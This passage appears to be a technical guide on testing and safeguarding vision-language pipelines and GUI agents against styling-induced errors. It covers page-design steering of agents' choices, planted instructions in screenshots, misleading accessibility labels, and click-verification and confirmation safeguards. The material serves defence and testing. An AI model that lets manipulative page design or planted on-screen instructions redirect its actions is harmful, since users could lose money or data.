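Suppose the margin for "neutral" over "positive" is 1.0 in plain type, 0.4 when "excellent" is green and 0.5 when it is bold. Neither change alone flips the label, but if their effects add, the predicted margin with both is 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the label becomes "positive". Duan and colleagues could explain 83.5% of the combined failures they analysed by adding the separate effects in this way. A suite that changes one factor at a time would miss these combined failures.

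An edit may change the right answer, so a change in the model's answer is not always an error. In VLTest, a separate VLM checks whether the edit changed the right answer before it receives the tested model's reply. It confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 suspected failures. In most of the other cases, the edit had changed the right answer. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with 89 to 95% of them. For styling tests, the corresponding check is whether the words are still legible and the styling is still decorative.

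A search through several hundred variants may also find one that changes the model's answer by chance. For commercial models, Duan and colleagues therefore reran each failure five times and counted it only if at least three reruns gave the wrong answer. They report that 2.3 to 4.7% of the original inputs gave varying answers, but each percentage represents only one or two of 38 to 45 inputs. For two of 43, the 95% interval is about 1 to 16%.

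Because a search targets inputs that cause failures, the number it finds does not estimate how often a pipeline fails on ordinary documents. The number is more useful for judging deliberate manipulation, where an attacker also searches for failures. The image generator in VLTest would need replacing for document tests, because it shrinks images to 256 by 256 pixels and can damage the text in them. A program that re-renders the page in each style would avoid both problems.

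### Repairs after a failed test

Testers can use the pattern of flips to choose a repair. If the flips occur mainly on misread pages, the pipeline needs larger images or a better font. If they occur on pages that the model read correctly, and only when a word is coloured, normalising the colour is the simplest remedy. After the repair, testers should rerun the whole suite. The flip rate should drop to the noise floor, and the pipeline should still pass the pairs for which the answer must change. A small set of pages with known answers will show whether accuracy has suffered.

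#### Sending documents by another route

Rerouting helps when a pipeline handles the same content well in one form and badly in another. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the medical and care-priority datasets by converting every file to the format that had worked best for each service and task. Conversion reduced decision violations by an average of 44.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for a majority vote over three runs in the original format.

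The larger figure is weak evidence about the quality of the answers. The average violation rate on these two datasets was 44.3% before conversion, so conversion removed nearly all violations. Converting every file to any single format, even the worst one, would have done the same, because no difference between formats would remain. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of quality. OpenAI's service scored 69.9% on the care-priority records in CSV and 98.7% after conversion to Markdown.

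Voting did little because three runs on the same file share any error the format causes. In a pipeline that reads page images, the equivalent of conversion would be to remove hidden words from a PDF's stored text, if that text is reliable, and send it instead of the page image. The best route may change when the model is updated, so the suite has to run again after each update.

#### Retraining the model

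Developers who can train the model have a third option. Sun and colleagues tested *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own output. Their aim was to close the gap between questions given as text and the same questions given as images. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers training questions as plain text and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program keeps the replies with a correct final answer.
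3. It pairs each reply with an image of the same question.
4. The model trains on these pairs until it produces similar reasoning from the image.

The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. After training on school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on image versions of such problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. Adapting only the language model worked as well as adapting both the language model and the vision encoder, while adapting only the encoder gave 85.3% accuracy. Keeping the replies with wrong answers reduced accuracy only slightly, so the method may work without an answer key.

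A smaller gap between text and image accuracy can also mean that text accuracy fell. After training on MMLU exam questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on MMLU shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5. But its image accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%, so its text accuracy must have dropped from 78.4% to 72.2% or less. Sun and colleagues state that all models maintained or improved their text performance, which is inconsistent with these figures. Training for style invariance carries the same risk, because a model can become consistent by doing worse on plain pages.

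Sun and colleagues did not test whether self-distillation reduces flips between styles. Developers could adapt it by pairing each reply with images in many styles and minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{s} \log p\big(y_x \mid r(x,s)\big)$$

where y_x is the model's reply to the words x as plain text. The loss is low when the model gives that same reply to every styled version. The training set would also need pages where styling carries meaning, with correspondingly different replies, or the model might learn to ignore struck-out clauses. The test suite should contain styles that were absent from training, since a model that has learned to ignore green may still react to orange.

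Teaching a model to notice styling is a separate problem and may be harder for some properties than for others. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA on 3,000 synthetic examples to help them identify how text is styled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on font size rose from 44.4% to 66.4%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on font family rose from 36.8% to 52.8%. Accuracy on regular, bold and italic type improved by at most 1.6 points in the three models they trained. On 250 questions, a 1.6-point gain is four more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

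A short round of fine-tuning is unlikely to make a model reliably recognise the binding terms of a contract when they are marked in bold. If the source file records the font weight, the pipeline can pass it to the model as text.

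## Screenshots and software agents

A software agent is a program that uses a VLM to operate a phone or computer. It takes a screenshot, prompts the model for the next step, performs the click or text entry that the model returns, and takes a new screenshot. The model usually specifies a click by its pixel coordinates, such as (640, 512). The agent acts on a wrong answer immediately, perhaps buying the wrong item before anyone can review the decision.

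### How page design affects an agent's choices

Styling can influence which item an agent picks from a list. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and changed the look of the first item on each page but not its words. Their 48 variants altered the item's colours, font, type size, sharpness, position, place in the list or card size (the card is the box that holds the item's picture and text). Four agents had 50 attempts at each variant. The table shows how often they clicked the item.

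| Agent | Unchanged page | Highest of the 48 variants | Lowest of the 48 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9% (24-pixel type) | 6.0% (in the sidebar) |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36.4% | 49.6% (orange background) | 5.5% (in the sidebar) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0% (card enlarged 1.5 times) | 6.0% (picture slightly blurred) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 77.0% (green background) | 3.0% (last in the list) |

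As in the sentiment experiment, chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest variants. If each figure covers 250 attempts (50 on each of five sites), chance alone would put the highest variant about six points above the true rate and the lowest about six points below it. Most of the differences in the table are much larger.

On average, a coloured background raised the click rate by 11.7 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, card size and position have strong effects, while fonts and text colour have minor ones. Individual agents do not always fit this pattern, so developers need to test their own. The five most effective variants for UI-TARS all changed the font or type size, and one purple background lowered GLM's click rate to 6%.

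Several hotels may suit the user equally well, so a different choice is not necessarily a mistake. When the user has a preference, clear instructions can reduce the page's influence. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how position, badges, price and ratings affect a shopping agent. If its coefficients are log-odds, as is usual in models of choice, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 8.9 (e^2.183) in September 2025. The factor fell to 4.4 when the agent was told to ignore position, and to 1.3 when it was also told to prioritise price. The badge contains words as well as styling, so some of its effect may be a reasonable response to information.

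Appearance can also determine whether an agent completes a task. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 short tasks in simple apps such as a calendar and a map. They used a default version of the apps, three versions with a different appearance and four with different content. UI-TARS removed a saved place from the map in 93% of runs with the default appearance, in all runs with the black-and-white or Brush Script version, and in none with the dark theme.

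UI-TARS varied most on this task, so its typical losses were smaller. The other agents did not consistently do worse with the dark theme. Some of the other differences are weak evidence. For example, GPT-4o's success rate at forwarding a message rose from 7.14% by default to 43% in Brush Script, but the lower rate could be a single success in 14 runs.

### Styling that shows state

Colour is often decorative in a document, but on a screen it frequently shows an element's state. For example, a disabled button can be greyed out, the open tab highlighted, and a field with an error outlined in red. If a normaliser makes all of these black on white, the agent may keep clicking a disabled button or miss the error that is blocking a form.

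Users also refer to colours in their instructions. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) includes tests where the agent is told to click a blue button but the button on the screen is red, so it should stop. Removing colour from screenshots could make a valid instruction look invalid too, because an agent told to click the red button would see only grey ones.

Agents misread state even on unaltered screens. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 8,184 instructions to turn a setting on or off. In half the cases the setting was already correct, so the agent should have done nothing. The table shows how often agents clicked anyway, before and after training on similar examples.

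| Agent | Any click, before training | Click on the switch itself, before training | Any click, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1% | 28.7% | 3.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7% | 11.1% | 2.5% |

The training taught agents to identify the current state, work out the desired state and click only if the two differ. Its benefit may be overstated, because AI models labelled the data and a manual check of 200 samples found only 91% of the states correct. A perfect agent would therefore score about 91%, yet the trained OS-Atlas matched the labelled action type in 96% of cases, so it had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes. On 20 live tasks, training raised OS-Atlas's success rate from 10% to 55%, but UI-TARS's only from 35% to 40%.

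A normaliser for screens should therefore leave buttons, switches and form fields alone. If it has to recolour them, the pipeline can read each control's state from the element tree and pass it to the model as text, for example "Submit button: disabled".

### Recolouring without moving anything

A normaliser can rearrange the words of a document because the model only has to read them. An agent's click, however, refers to a position on the live screen. A normalised copy of the screenshot must therefore keep every element in place:

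$$\text{box}_N(e) = \text{box}(e) \quad \text{for every element } e$$

Here box(e) is the rectangle element e occupies on the live screen, and box_N(e) is its rectangle in the copy. Suppose a normaliser reprints the page in larger type, which pushes a 32-pixel-tall "Pay" button down by 24 pixels in the copy. If the model takes its click coordinates from the centre of the button in the copy, the click lands 24 pixels below the centre of the real button. The real button extends only 16 pixels below its centre, so the click misses it and may hit something else.

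Recolouring, greyscale conversion and contrast changes keep elements in place, but changing the font or type size usually does not. Restyling the live page would keep click positions matched to the screenshot, but the new layout might hide a button or push it off the screen.

Shrinking the whole screenshot is safe if the software converts the coordinates back. When a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot is shrunk to 1280 by 720, a click at (400, 300) in the smaller image corresponds to (600, 450) on the screen. A second resize unknown to the developers would make this conversion wrong. The agent in *WebFovea* (2026) sends screenshots at 1440 by 810 pixels, a size that the model's API does not resample. If text is too small to read after shrinking, Anthropic advises users to enlarge it in the app rather than change the display resolution.

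Recolouring can neutralise an orange background, but not a large card or a place at the top of the list. To remove those influences, a program could extract the items from the page, list them as plain text in random order and have the model choose one. The agent would then click the chosen item on the real page. This loses any information in the pictures, so it works better for choosing flights than for choosing sofas.

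### Checking one click

Besides the element tree, browsers produce an *accessibility tree*, a simplified version for screen readers and other assistive software. According to *WebOperator* (2025), the accessibility tree exposes each element's role, state and properties. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree.

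A program can use either tree to check a click before it happens. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice for £40:

1. The model returns the position (640, 512) and the label it read there, "Pay £40.00".
2. The program asks the browser which element is on top at that position.
3. It looks up that element's role, label and state in the tree.
4. It compares the two labels, ignoring capitals and extra spaces but not digits.
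5. If the labels match and the element is an enabled button, the program clicks. If not, it takes a new screenshot or asks the user.

The table shows some possible results.

| Element on top at the click position | Result |
|---|---|
| Button "Pay £40.00", enabled | click |
| Button "Pay £40.00", disabled | look for a missing entry in the form |
| Button "Pay £400.00", enabled | stop and ask the user |
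| Dialog "Subscribe to our newsletter" | take a new screenshot |
| Image without a label | use another check, such as OCR |

Missed clicks are common enough to make this useful. In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) gave 19 models instructions that identified an element by its position relative to another, such as left or right of it. No model clicked inside the correct element more than 32% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always clicked when a setting needed changing, but only about 20% of their clicks hit the right switch.

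Comparing labels does not help when several elements have the same label, such as the "Delete" buttons in a list of files, so the program also has to compare the file name next to the button. *WebOperator* similarly compares neighbouring elements to decide whether a page has returned to an earlier state.

A correct click on an unaltered page can also fail the check. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) includes 225 cases from unedited live websites in which the screenshot and the page structure didn't match. In some cases, an element's accessibility label was unrelated to its visible text. In others, a clock or counter changed between the times when the page structure and the screenshot were recorded. Accepting a match with either the visible text or the accessibility label would prevent some of these false alarms, as would recording the page structure and the screenshot as close together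 as possible.

The program should check each value the model reads from a screenshot against nearby page text, without waiting for the model to request it. *WebFovea* gave its model a tool for this check, but the tool fixed no tasks. The model was often confident when it was wrong, so it could not reliably judge when to check.

### Where the tree is no help

Words inside a picture are usually missing from the tree, unless the page's author has added a description. A remote desktop is an extreme case, because the whole screen of the other computer may appear as a single image. The pipeline can run OCR on the area around the click instead, but both readings then come from the same pixels.

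Some websites use custom fonts that make the stored characters differ from the visible digits. The tool in *WebFovea* replaces these characters with question marks. On one site, the replaced characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the agent needed.

An element can also be in the tree while something else covers it. A program that only searches the tree for "Pay £40.00" will find the button even when a cookie notice is in front of it. Checking which element is on top at the click position avoids this mistake.

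#### Pages that change before the click

A page may change while the model is deciding what to do. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten desktop tasks. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on 14 changing pages, five of them real websites. In five cases the layout changed, for example when a pop-up covered a link. The three agents that identified their target by its place in the page's structure handled all five, while the seven that clicked on coordinates failed them all. All ten agents failed the cases where information changed. In one, the user's limit for a ticket was $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked "buy".

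The safeguard records changes to the page while the model is working and cancels the click if any could matter. With it, an agent that had failed all 14 cases made no such mistakes in ten runs of each. A warning in the agent's instructions had no effect. The safeguard added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which the page could still change unnoticed.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can cause needless alerts, but they do not report how often this happens. Their safeguard also tries to ignore cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, so it might miss a field that turns red to show an error. Xu compares a new screenshot with the old one just before the click, which can detect a change of colour but not a change that leaves the pixels the same. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes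 another option, which is to find the target again on the live page before each step and compare the result with the expected one afterwards.

#### Pages that agree with themselves

The party that writes a page's content can also write its tree. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes this limitation for advertisements. A match therefore shows only that the page is consistent. Before a payment, the program should also compare the amount and the payee with the user's instructions or the original invoice, which the page's author does not control. Labels in the tree can also contain words that are not visible on the screen, like the hidden text in a PDF.

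The check also cannot detect when a page's design has steered the agent's choice. If an orange background attracts the agent to an expensive hotel, the screenshot and the tree will both show that hotel's name at the click position. If the user asked for the cheapest hotel, a program can compare the prices in the tree. If the user gave no such criterion, developers have to rely on testing the agent with different page designs before they deploy it.

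### False alarms over a long task

On single documents, most alarms are false when steering is rare. An agent has the further problem that one task may involve dozens of checks. If each check raises a false alarm with probability α, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n checks is

$$P = 1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

| False-alarm rate per check | 2 checks | 10 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
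| 5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, checking every step would interrupt about 92% of 50-step tasks, with an average of 2.5 false alarms per task. In practice, alarms may cluster on a few badly built websites, which would interrupt fewer tasks but leave the average at 2.5, so some users would get many alarms. A 0.1% rate would interrupt only about 5% of tasks, but confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 correct steps without an alarm, as with flip rates.

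Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong, s the share of wrong steps that the check catches, L the loss from a wrong step and c the cost of a needless interruption. A check pays for itself if

$$p\,s\,L > (1-p)\,\alpha\,c$$

Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, the check catches 80% of them, its false-alarm rate is 5% and an interruption costs the user £1 in time. False alarms then cost about 5p per check on average. For a payment where a mistake would cost £200, the check saves an average of £1.60, so it is worthwhile. For scrolling, where a mistake might cost a penny, the average saving is less than a hundredth of a penny.

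### Choosing which steps to check

Checks therefore belong on steps that are hard or impossible to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages. If an agent opens the wrong menu, it can usually see the mistake in the next screenshot and go back. If only two steps in a 50-step task need a check, a 5% false-alarm rate per check interrupts about 10% of tasks.

Before a consequential step, the program should check every entry as well as the final button, because earlier mistakes may still be in the form. An agent might type the wrong amount at step 20, switch on "repeat every month" at step 25 and then correctly click "Pay" at step 30. Before that click, the program should compare the payee, amount, date and all selected options with the user's instructions.

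Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, recommends that a person confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences, such as making financial transactions, agreeing to terms of service and accepting cookies. Cookie notices are so common that asking a person to confirm each one could cause many interruptions.

Anthropic also screens screenshots automatically for planted instructions. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Computer use* documentation, if the screening finds a possible attack, the model asks the user for confirmation before its next action. This screening is unlikely to flag an orange background, which contains no instruction. In Anthropic's desktop product, the agent also needs permission to use each app, and some sensitive apps, including trading platforms, are blocked by default.

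User confirmations can save time as well as prevent harm. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a study in which 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The researchers placed confirmations during the task, at the points expected to minimise total time. This reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But a schedule that minimises time may not include a confirmation before a payment, so developers would still have to add one before any step the user cannot undo.
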